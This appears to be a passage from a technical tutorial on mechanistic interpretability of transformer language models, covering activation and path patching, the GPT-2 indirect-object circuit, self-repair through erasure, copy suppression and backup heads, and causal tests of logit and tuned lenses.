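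Replacing a component's output (patching) and removing it (ablation) can also give different results. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses both and warns that patching can change a response even when other components preserve it after an ablation. For instance, if three heads each add +2 for "Texas", removing one leaves +4, but replacing its write with one that scores −6 leaves −2. The replacement shows that the head can overturn the preference, but doesn't show that the preference depended on it. The paper also cautions that a successful replacement doesn't show that the chosen heads could do the task alone, because the rest of the model is still running.

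### Tracing a path from one head to another

A total effect doesn't show which route the influence took. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures the influence of one head, the sender, on a chosen receiver:

1. Record all activations on the original prompt and on a second prompt.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender's write from the second prompt. Keep every other head at its original output, but recompute the MLPs and normalisations.
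3. Save the value that the receiver takes in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the saved value, and recompute everything after it.

The effect of that path is the change in the target in the last run. The receiver can be the final residual state or one of a head's inputs, such as the query vector that the head compares with earlier positions to set its attention weights. Path patching can show whether head A acts only through head B, or acts on the output directly while B strengthens A's signal.

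Wang and colleagues call a path direct if it passes through no other attention head, even if it passes through MLPs. McGrath and colleagues use a narrower definition that holds the MLPs fixed too. In the worked example, the head's direct effect on the output is 1 by the narrower definition. By the broader one, it is 0.5 if the layer that removes most of the score is an MLP, and 3 if it is an attention layer. Two studies can therefore correctly report very different direct effects for the same head.

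Measuring paths one at a time can miss what several receivers transmit together. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) therefore zeroes one head while holding four later heads at their original outputs. If the four transmitted the whole effect, holding them fixed would remove all of it. Doing so removed only about 3 per cent, and holding four unrelated heads fixed increased the effect by a similar amount. The influence must have gone through MLPs, through many other heads with small contributions, or straight to the output.

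### A worked case: the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues applied these methods to prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 Small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. The average difference was 3.56.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They replaced what each head wrote directly to the final residual state with what it wrote on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Only a few late heads had large effects. Three of these, in layers 9 and 10, raised the logit difference, and the researchers called them name-mover heads. At the last position, these heads directed an average of 59 per cent of their attention to the indirect object, and they seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. When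 the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name ranked among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads lowered the logit of the name they attended to.

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a significant effect when the name movers' queries were the receivers. These S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") mostly attend to the second "John". Their output at the last position makes the name movers attend less to the first "John".

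The S-inhibition heads did not have large direct effects on the output. To measure their influence, Wang and colleagues replaced the writes of all four with writes from altered sentences and recomputed everything downstream. Some alterations changed the subject's name, and others reversed the order of the first two names, so the position signal pointed to "Mary". The table gives the resulting logit difference.

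| Information about the subject's name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random other name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Indirect object's name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

When both kinds of information were reversed, the model favoured "John" nearly as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The S-inhibition heads therefore determined which name the model chose, although direct logit attribution would attribute most of the preference to the name movers. The table also shows that the effect of the same four heads on the same task ranges from $3.55 - 2.45 = 1.10$ to $3.55 + 3.16 = 6.71$, depending on the replacement.

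Heads earlier in the chain have no direct effect. Some of them write at the second "John", signalling that the name has already appeared and at which position. The unembedding at the last position never receives these writes, so their shares of the answer are exactly zero. When Wang and colleagues replaced these writes with ones from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference still fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads.

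A component's total effect also depends on the layer at which the reading is taken. The name movers write nothing before layer 9, so the S-inhibition heads can influence a reading through them after layer 10 but not after layer 8. The S-inhibition heads' total effect on the reading may therefore rise sharply between these layers, even though those heads write nothing new.

The full circuit contains 26 heads. It retained 87 per cent of the original logit difference when all the other heads were mean-ablated. But Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found one for which the gap was 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. The full model must therefore have other ways of doing the task. For example, some heads take over when the name movers are removed.

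Conversely, a component can have a large share but little total effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studied models that had to use one relevant passage in a long text. Some heads contributed strongly to the correct answer's logit but drew mainly on other parts of the text. Mean-ablating them did no more damage than ablating random heads, while ablating heads that drew on the relevant passage made the answers much worse. The paper measured damage by the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, so it could have missed a loss of confidence that left the words unchanged.

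### How the second prompt and the metric change the answer

Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key words. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares this with replacing the words by similar ones. Zhang and Nanda ran the largest GPT-2 on corrupted prompts about facts and restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect of restoring them had a clear peak around layer 16 when the prompts were corrupted with noise, but the peak was between a fifth and a half as high when words were replaced.

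Their results on the indirect-object task suggest a reason. On clean prompts, the name movers gave about 58 per cent of their attention to the indirect object. Noise on the second "John" split their attention almost evenly between the two names. When Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, they recovered the full logit difference if they had corrupted the prompt by replacing the name, but only about half if they had used noise. The noise seems to have both removed the information about "John" and disrupted the name movers.

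The result also depends on which word changes. Zhang and Nanda's tests missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every variant found all three when they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John" instead. They tested only denoising, on models with up to 6 billion parameters.

Probability is a poor measure of a component that makes the correct answer less likely. After the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", the correct name's probability averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted such a head only if patching it lowered the probability by at least about 0.027. Patching one of the heads that work against the name movers lowered it by only 0.022, so they missed that head, though it stood out clearly when they used the logit difference.

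The choice of metric can change where a fact appears to be located. Zhang and Nanda compared the effects of MLPs at the last token of a subject's name with those at its middle tokens. The ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured the logit difference.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can also mislead. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model and makes its output more uniform will lower the wrong answer's logit. This raises the logit difference, as if the patch had restored the right answer. They therefore recommend checking the two logits separately.

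Accuracy often fails to show the effect of an ablation. GPT-2 Small answered none of Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5 per cent of the copying examples right, and an ablation could reduce its confidence without changing any answers. The log-probability of the correct answer was still informative on both tasks.

For a reading at a middle layer, we use the same procedure as for the output, but stop the run at layer $l$ and apply the lens. The logit difference is again a sensible metric. A change in the lens's top word is a poor metric, because that word may have been only slightly ahead of the next.

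### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching every component separately takes many runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate:

$$Y - Y(\text{do}(Z = z')) \approx (z - z') \cdot \frac{\partial Y}{\partial z}$$

The gradient on the right measures how the target responds to small changes in the write, including effects through later components. A single backward pass gives the gradients for every component. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) treats the method as a first-order Taylor expansion of activation patching.

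The estimate fails when the response to a large change differs from the response to a small one. For example, suppose a later neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs on unchanged. If its input is −1, a small change has no effect, so the gradient is zero. A patch that raises the input to 2 raises the output by 2, but attribution patching would predict no change. The estimate is useful for selecting components to test with real patches, but a low estimate alone can't rule a component out.

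### States the model would not reach by itself

An intervention can put the network into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that this is common across many kinds of intervention. It can happen even when every inserted value is natural. In the Dallas run, several heads might write information about Texas together. If we replace what one of them writes with what it wrote in the Chicago run, later layers receive a mixture of Texas and Illinois that perhaps no real prompt produces. Their response may tell us little about how they normally process information about either Texas or Illinois.

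Direct effects largely avoid this problem because no later component responds to the altered write, but total effects can't, since they are meant to include those responses. Some unnatural states are harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tries to distinguish these from the harmful ones by scoring detection methods on interventions for which the correct verdict is known.

A proposed algorithm can also be tested on ordinary text, without creating artificial internal states. If GPT-2 Small finds the indirect object by discounting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent,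 so the added length did not cause the errors. This result supports the proposed algorithm, but it can't show which heads carry it out, because any set of components that discounted repeated names would make the same mistake.

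## When later components cancel or compensate

Suppose a head writes +4 in favour of "Texas", every normalisation scale is 1, and setting the head's write to zero lowers the output by only 1.2. Some later component must have offset the other 2.8. Two quite different networks fit this description.

In the erasing network, the head writes 4 and a later MLP always removes 70 per cent of what the head writes, so the output is 4 − 2.8 = 1.2. Removing the head lowers it to 0. Rushing and Nanda (2024) illustrate erasure with the same proportions in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, where one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one adds $-0.7x$ in response. In the backup network, a second head adds 2.8 only when the first head's write is missing, so removing the first head lowers the output from 4 to 2.8.

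| Measurement | Erasing network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|
| Head's direct effect | 4 | 4 |
| Head's total effect | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rise in the later component's write after the ablation | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Later component's write on the original run | −2.8 | 0 |
| Output on the original run | 1.2 | 4 |
| Output with the head at half strength | 0.6 | 2 |
| Output with the head at zero | 0 | 2.8 |

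Researchers call the rise of 2.8 self-repair in both networks, and the head's direct and total effects are also the same in both. The networks differ in the original run, where the later component writes −2.8 in the erasing network and nothing in the backup network. This affects how much credit the head deserves. In the erasing network, only 1.2 of the head's 4 points remain in the output. In the backup network, the head supplies the whole output, even though the model would have reached 2.8 without it.

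Halving the head's write also distinguishes the two networks. In the one with the erasing MLP, the MLP removes 1.4 of the remaining 2, which leaves 0.6. In the one with the backup head, the output is 2, because the backup stays off when the first head's write isn't missing. Halving the write therefore lowers the second network's output more than removing it does.

But a backup head could also respond gradually, by replacing 70 per cent of whatever is missing. If $s$ is the strength of the first head's write, from 0 to 1, the outputs are

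$$\text{erasing: } 4s - 2.8s = 1.2s$$

$$\text{gradual backup: } 4s + 2.8(1-s) = 2.8 + 1.2s$$

At half strength, the gradual backup gives 3.4, midway between 2.8 and 4. The half-strength test therefore shows whether a later component switches on or responds in proportion, while the original run shows whether it was adding, subtracting or doing nothing. An MLP that removes 70 per cent of the head's write, and also adds 2.8 for some unrelated reason, would behave exactly like the gradual backup head, so calling it erasure or backup is only a choice of description.

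Reading the prediction between the head and the later component avoids the problem. The head's total effect at that point is 4 in both networks, and it drops to 1.2 only in readings taken after the later component writes its output.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components clear space in the residual stream by removing what earlier ones wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in gelu-4l, a small model that Neel Nanda trained on web text and Python code. The model has four layers, numbered from 0, and a 512-dimensional residual stream.

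To follow a write $w$ through the model, they measured how much of it a later state $h$ still contains:

$$\text{projection ratio} = \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if the write is still fully present and 0 if the state has nothing along the write's direction. Unlike a share of the logits, it doesn't involve the final normalisation, so growth in the state's scale can't be mistaken for erasure.

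On 300 random text samples, the ratio for L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0) rose to about 1 when the head wrote, stayed there through layer 1, and fell almost to zero at the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2. Together they removed a median of 90.7 per cent of what it wrote, and more than 112 per cent in a quarter of cases.

Opposite writes don't establish erasure, because the six heads might write the same vector on every prompt, or some earlier component might drive both them and L0H2. Rushing and Nanda explicitly exclude the case of a common cause from their definition. To test whether the six heads depend on L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's write from the vectors that the heads copy, but left it in the residual stream. The projection ratio after layer 2's heads rose from 0.12 in the ordinary run to 0.91,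 so most of the erasure depended on L0H2's write. The ratio still fell somewhat in later layers, so other components probably erase the write too.

To see how this affects direct logit attribution, they compared L0H2's share of the logit difference between the model's top two tokens with the erasing heads' share. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the writes that depended on L0H2. The two shares had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61 per cent of L0H2's share. The shares still add up exactly to the output, because the erasing heads get a negative share for what they remove. But looking at L0H2's positive share alone is a mistake, and someone who ranks the components and keeps only the top few would make it.

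Janiak and colleagues also built four prompts on which direct logit attribution is misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model gives "bottom" a logit 1.07 higher than "top", and the method attributes a sizeable contribution to L0H2. They replaced the input to L0H2 with unrelated text 300 times, and its contribution hardly changed, so L0H2 would have raised "bottom" relative to "top" whatever the prompt was about. The same happened on the other three prompts, for "State", "Church" and a double underscore in Python code. When they replaced the inputs to the four other heads with the largest contributions, those contributions changed a great deal.

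This last test detects a constant write, not an erased one, since a head can add the same vector to every prompt without anything later removing it. The evidence of erasure comes from the projection ratios. The researchers also chose the four words because they matched L0H2's usual write, so the prompts show that a large share can be misleading, but not how often it is. The study covers one head in one small model.

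### A head that suppresses copied words

A component can also cancel a prediction without copying the earlier write and reversing it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, one of the two heads that work against the name movers in the indirect-object task. They found that it does much the same thing on ordinary text, in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and".
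2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

This usually helps, because GPT-2 Small predicts repeated words too often. For example, in a sentence about Adobe users and their easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the model tends to predict a third "Adobe" right after the second.

The evidence comes partly from the head's weights. For about 85 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, if the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For about 96 per cent of the vocabulary, the head attends most to a token when the current vector contains only that token's unembedding vector. McDougall and colleagues note that this idealised setting doesn't fully match how the head works on real text.

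They therefore tested the account on real text as well. They kept only the part of L10H7's write that lowers the logits of words it attends to, and only for the 5 per cent of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly. Everything else they removed or replaced with averages. Let $D_{\text{kept}}$ be the average KL divergence between the model's original output and its output after this operation, and $D_{\text{all}}$ the same average when they replaced the head's whole direct contribution. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

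$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{kept}}}{D_{\text{all}}} = 76.9\%$$

The account doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a word, or by how much.

Copy suppression does explain why ablating a copying head leads to self-repair. L10H7 attends to "love" because earlier components predicted "love". If we remove those components, L10H7 has much less to suppress, and part of the lost logit comes back. As in the erasing network, the later component was already opposing the earlier ones before the ablation.

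### Backup heads in the indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair when they mean-ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 Small. These heads appeared to supply most of the logit difference between the correct and incorrect names, yet ablating them reduced it by only 5 per cent. Several other heads that had contributed little before the ablation then copied the correct name to the output.

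The researchers picked the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation, called them backup name movers, and checked what they did on ordinary runs. Four already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both. One mostly copied the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Many of the backup heads were therefore already doing something with names before the ablation.

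McDougall and colleagues worked out how much of the self-repair came from which heads. Let $x_c$ be head $c$'s contribution to the logit difference on the original run and $y_c$ its contribution after the ablation. The head's part of the self-repair is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all the heads downstream of the name movers. L10H7 and a similar head in layer 11 accounted for 39 per cent, almost all of it because they had less to suppress. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which had not opposed the answer strongly to begin with. A single ablation thus set off both of the patterns in the toy networks, and the total effect alone would not have separated them.

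Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads also copy names on other kinds of text, even without ablation. In the indirect-object task, the heads also copied names when the researchers gave them the residual state that the name movers normally receive. Both groups may respond to the same signal that a name should come next, and the name movers may normally remove that signal after copying the name. If so, "backup" describes how these heads behave on one task, not their general function.

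Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused self-repair. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which would favor models in which other components can replace the missing ones. Later work on a larger model showed that self-repair can occur without dropout.

### The Hydra effect in a larger model

McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For every layer, they compared its direct effect on the logit of the model's top token with how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its outputs on other prompts.

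For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than the direct effect implies. One would expect at least as much, since the ablation also removes something that later layers may need. The two measures were only weakly correlated, except in the late layers.

To see why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and recomputed the direct effects of all the others. In two examples, layer 20, a later attention layer, contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers' contributions hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They also found that some late MLP layers that normally lowered the top token's logit lowered it by less after the ablation.

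For each ablation, they then added up the changes in the direct effects of all the later layers:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{k\ \text{later}} \big(\text{direct effect}_k^{\text{ablated}} - \text{direct effect}_k^{\text{original}}\big)$$

At attention layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit between the ablated layer's direct effect and this compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance. That figure measures how closely the data fit the line, not how much of the lost logit the later layers restored. If an ablation removes 1, 2 and 4 points on three prompts and the later layers restore 0.7, 1.4 and 2.8, the line fits perfectly although they restore only 70 per cent. McGrath and colleagues estimated that compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit in the middle layers, where it was strongest.

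The good fit doesn't show which toy network the model resembles, because an MLP that erases 70 per cent of a write and a backup head that replaces 70 per cent of it would put these three prompts on the same line. The changes in individual layers are more informative. In early layers, most of the compensation came from attention layers that contributed more. By layer 22, the MLPs were the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs that erased less. The 92 per cent figure, the study's best known, is therefore mainly a result about erasure, despite the name of the effect.

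The researchers were puzzled that a model would use parameters to compensate for damage that never happens in use. They speculated that training may sometimes break a component, so that a model learns better if it has other components that can replace it, but they did not test this. Their result rules out dropout as a necessary cause of self-repair, though dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

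### Single heads on ordinary text

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on general text, in most cases a million tokens. They measured the change in the correct token's logit and subtracted the change in the ablated head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

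If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative value for a helpful head would mean that later components contributed less to the logit without it.

Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, but on average it didn't restore their full direct effect. The amount of repair varied enormously from token to token, even for a single head, ranging from almost none to enough to raise the correct token's logit above its value before the ablation. Some heads with large direct effects showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the damage from an ablation.

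Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Pythia runs each layer's heads and MLP in parallel, so no attention head or MLP comes after these heads, and only the final normalisation could have compensated. Suppose the model prefers one token to another by 10, the head's direct effect is 1, and ablating the head shrinks the normalisation scale by about 2 per cent. The remaining preference of 9 then grows to about 9.18, so the ablation lowers the preference by 0.82 instead of 1. The normalisation has only magnified what the other components wrote, but the model appears to have repaired 18 per cent of the loss. Holding the scale fixed in direct logit attribution causes the same error.

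An ablation tends to shrink the scale because a head with a large direct effect often writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream. On the 2 per cent of tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most, resample ablation lowered the scale on 91 per cent of them, mean ablation on 99 per cent and zero ablation on all of them. Across many layers of several models, the change in scale made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, a figure Rushing and Nanda call a rough guide. The scale's contribution was often larger than the whole direct effect, which made the averages too extreme to interpret, so they capped it at 100 per cent on each token before averaging.

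A second mechanism is erasure by individual neurons. When the researchers ablated a head in Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models they examined, the neurons that compensated most usually did so by lowering the correct token's logit less than they had before the ablation. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their changes largely cancelled out.

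Rushing and Nanda relate self-repair to iterative inference, the idea that each layer improves a running guess. If several heads can do the same job, the first may do it and leave a signal that it is done, and a later head may do it if that signal is missing. In one test, they added a head's output back into the same head's input. Some heads then wrote less, and in GPT-2 Medium, L21H1 reduced its output in proportion to the amount added. However, in informal observations, heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue repeated sequences didn't seem to have replacements.

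They concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single clear explanation. They were less worried about its effect on circuit analysis. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a head that loses half its apparent importance will often still be identified as important. The analysis is more likely to miss components near the cut-off and those for which self-repair is complete.

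### Compensation as a standing response

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in their October 2026 preprint, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, later components always respond in fixed proportion to an earlier signal, and some of them oppose it. An ablation weakens the signal and so reduces their opposition, without any component switching on in response. Copy suppression, erasure and many apparent backup components would all be examples.

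To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal by measured amounts. They asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict, and these neurons formed the core.

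Let $m$ be the average of a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and let $\Delta$ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement in question. A dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

For example, suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. For the true statement, $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$, so $a(\lambda) = 4 + 2\lambda$.

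| Activation | Dose | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | The original run |
| 5 | +½ | Half of the difference from the midpoint |
| 4 | 0 | No sign of which statement it is |
| 2 | −1 | The value on the false statement |
| 0 | −2 | Zero ablation |

Zero ablation here pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement, so the later layers get a stronger signal for "False" than either prompt would give them. If the two activations were 6 and 5, the same ablation would have a dose of −11. Mean and resample ablation also give different doses on different prompts, and the researcher doesn't choose them. If later components respond in proportion to the dose, this variation alone would make self-repair look noisy, which could explain some of what Rushing and Nanda saw.

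At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later neuron or direction contributed to the right verdict. They replaced its activation with the one it takes on the partner statement, where the core neuron had received the same dose, and recorded the fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. This is a total effect. Their proposed law is

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

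Here $E_r$ is the contribution of the direction $r$, $\text{own}_r$ is what it contributes when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is its response to the signal. A direction is called a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative and a relay if it is positive. A counterweight with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes −2 on the original run, +1 at the midpoint and +4 with the signal reversed. Someone who compared only the first and last values might think the counterweight had switched from opposing the answer to supporting it, although it followed the same rule throughout.

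In the toy networks, the erasing MLP's own contribution is 0 and the gradual backup head's is 2.8, but both have a slope of −2.8. The law therefore covers both and excludes only the backup head that switches on. The real models seem to contain both kinds of counterweight. Most of the directions that Ahmad and colleagues list for Gemma and Qwen opposed the right verdict on the original run. In Llama, eight of the fourteen listed directions contributed almost nothing until the dose changed.

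### How well the law holds

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Among these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

A component that switched on would also contribute more at low doses than at high ones, so a reliable slope is not yet evidence for a straight line. The test that separates the toy networks is better. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran the models at +½ and −½. The lines predicted the new values with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range, and explained between 65 and 91 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. This counts against sudden switching in most of these directions but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. They also had to allow separate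 own contributions for true and false statements, because otherwise the law failed on Mistral.

Changes in the normalisation scale explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in an audit of three of the models, with 50 pairs of statements each. Rushing and Nanda reported 30 per cent, but the experiments were different. Removing a whole head on the tokens where it matters most can change the length of the final vector considerably, while setting one or two neurons to values they take on similar prompts changes it very little. A change of scale also only multiplies a direct contribution by a positive number, so it can't explain why many of the counterweights switched from opposition to support.

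The models' weights, which are fixed before any ablation, provide some independent support. Directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output vector tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, the same alignment predicted a direction's contribution on the original run about equally well, so the alignment may reflect how strongly a direction affects the verdict in general.

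The evidence comes mostly from one task, at one token. The researchers also chose the later directions by their vocabulary labels, keeping only those whose output vectors strongly raised or lowered words related to truth or falsity. Counterweights might be less common among directions without such labels, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about models in general. A test on the indirect-object task extended the evidence somewhat. Of the ten heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit that the intervention could reach, seven followed the law and three didn't. All seven were counterweights, so "backup" seems to be a misleading name for them.

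The range of doses is a more serious limit. Ahmad and colleagues claim a straight line only between −1 and +1, and in their own results it bends beyond that range. One Gemma neuron's contribution, summed over true and false statements, rose from about −2.1 at a dose of +1 to +1.1 at −1. At that rate it would have been about 10.7 at a dose of −7, but it was only 3.9. Zero ablation can fall well outside the range where the line holds, and they did not test the law on ordinary text. The law describes well how these models respond to moderate changes in one signal, but it doesn't yet explain the results of the earlier ablation studies.

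## Whether the model uses what a lens can read

The last of the four claims behind an attribution is that the model uses what the lens reads. "Texas" is readable in a hidden state if a fixed lens ranks it high, say among its top five words, and doesn't rank other U.S. states equally high. The model uses "Texas" from that hidden state if changing this content alone changes the answer to match. On the Dallas prompt, replacing Texas with California should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". Readability depends on the hidden state and the lens, while use also depends on the task, since content that determines the answer to one question may not affect the answer to another.

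A small example shows how the two can separate. Let $x$ be +1 when the prompt is about Texas and −1 when it is about another state, and let

$$h = x\,r + x\,u$$

where $r$ and $u$ are perpendicular directions. The lens scores "Texas" along $r$, and the later layers respond only to $u$. The lens is then right on every prompt, but removing $r$ from the state wouldn't change the answer. Removing $u$ would change the answer and leave the reading as it was. If the state held only the part along $u$, "Texas" would not be readable at all, though the model would still use it.

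Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses what a lens can read for some tasks but not for others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave it different tasks on passages that never named their own language. On a Spanish passage, they used the Jacobian lens's directions to swap "Spanish" for "French" at the question's tokens. The model then said "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the language's name was about equally readable in all the tasks, although only some of the answers depended on it. The swap covered only the question's tokens, so the continuation may have drawn on the passage directly, but it didn't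 depend on the copy of "Spanish" that the lens showed at the question.

A model can also use information that a lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue text with a fixed line width. It broke the lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of the width in some form, but no numbers appeared among the lens's top words. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked for the width of the same passage, numbers did appear. The model answered "46", and the same swap changed its answer to "65". An auditor who found no numbers in the first task might have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't tracking the width.

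### Causal tests of the tuned lens

To test whether the model relies on the same features as the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues set two conditions. A direction that strongly affects the lens's output should also strongly affect the model's, and it should move both outputs towards the same words.

To check the first condition, they developed causal basis extraction, which searches for the directions that matter most to the lens. Let $f$ be the tuned lens at one layer and $v$ a direction of length one. The influence of $v$ is

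$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

where $r(h, v)$ is the state after mean ablation along $v$. If the state's component along $v$ is 5 and the average over the dataset is 2, the ablation subtracts $3v$. The search finds the direction with the largest influence, then the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on.

Belrose and colleagues then ablated the same directions in the model itself, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. The model was somewhat more sensitive than the lens, since even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

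This is good evidence that the tuned lens does not generally depend on features that the model ignores. It is much weaker evidence about a single reading, because each influence is an average over many tokens. Suppose that ablating a direction changes the model's output by 1 bit on one token in ten and not at all on the rest. Its influence is 0.1 bits, the same as that of a direction whose ablation changes the output by 0.1 bits on every token. If the lens relies on the first direction to give "Texas" on the Dallas prompt, we can't tell from the average whether the model relies on it there too. The KL divergence measures how much an output changes, but not which words become more or less likely. And because Belrose and colleagues ablated each direction at every position at once, some of the effect on one prediction may have come through the states at earlier words.

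Their second test, stimulus-response alignment, does take the words into account. The stimulus is the change in the lens's output after an intervention, and the response is the change in the model's output. Both are changes in log-probabilities, measured relative to their average over the vocabulary. The alignment is the cosine similarity between them, with extra weight on tokens to which the model assigns high probability. For example, with three equally weighted tokens, a stimulus of (1, −1, 0) and a response of (2, −2, 0) have an alignment of 1, because they differ only in size. If the response is (1, 0, −1) instead, the alignment is 0.5.

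The intervention replaced a state's components along the lens's ten most influential directions with those from a random other input, one token at a time. In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Some rise is inevitable, since fewer layers remain between the lens and the output. The comparison between lenses is more informative, but it is also an average, and it covers ten directions together rather than the top word of a single reading.

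### Swapping one word for another

The Jacobian lens allows a test of a particular word, because it has a direction for every token at each layer. For token $t$ this is $v_t = J_l^{\top} u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's column in the unembedding. To swap a source word $s$ for a target word $t$, Gurnee and colleagues put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute

$$c = V^{+} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\pi(c) - c)$$

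Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the amounts of the two directions that together best match the state, and $\pi$ swaps those two amounts. The rest of the state stays the same.

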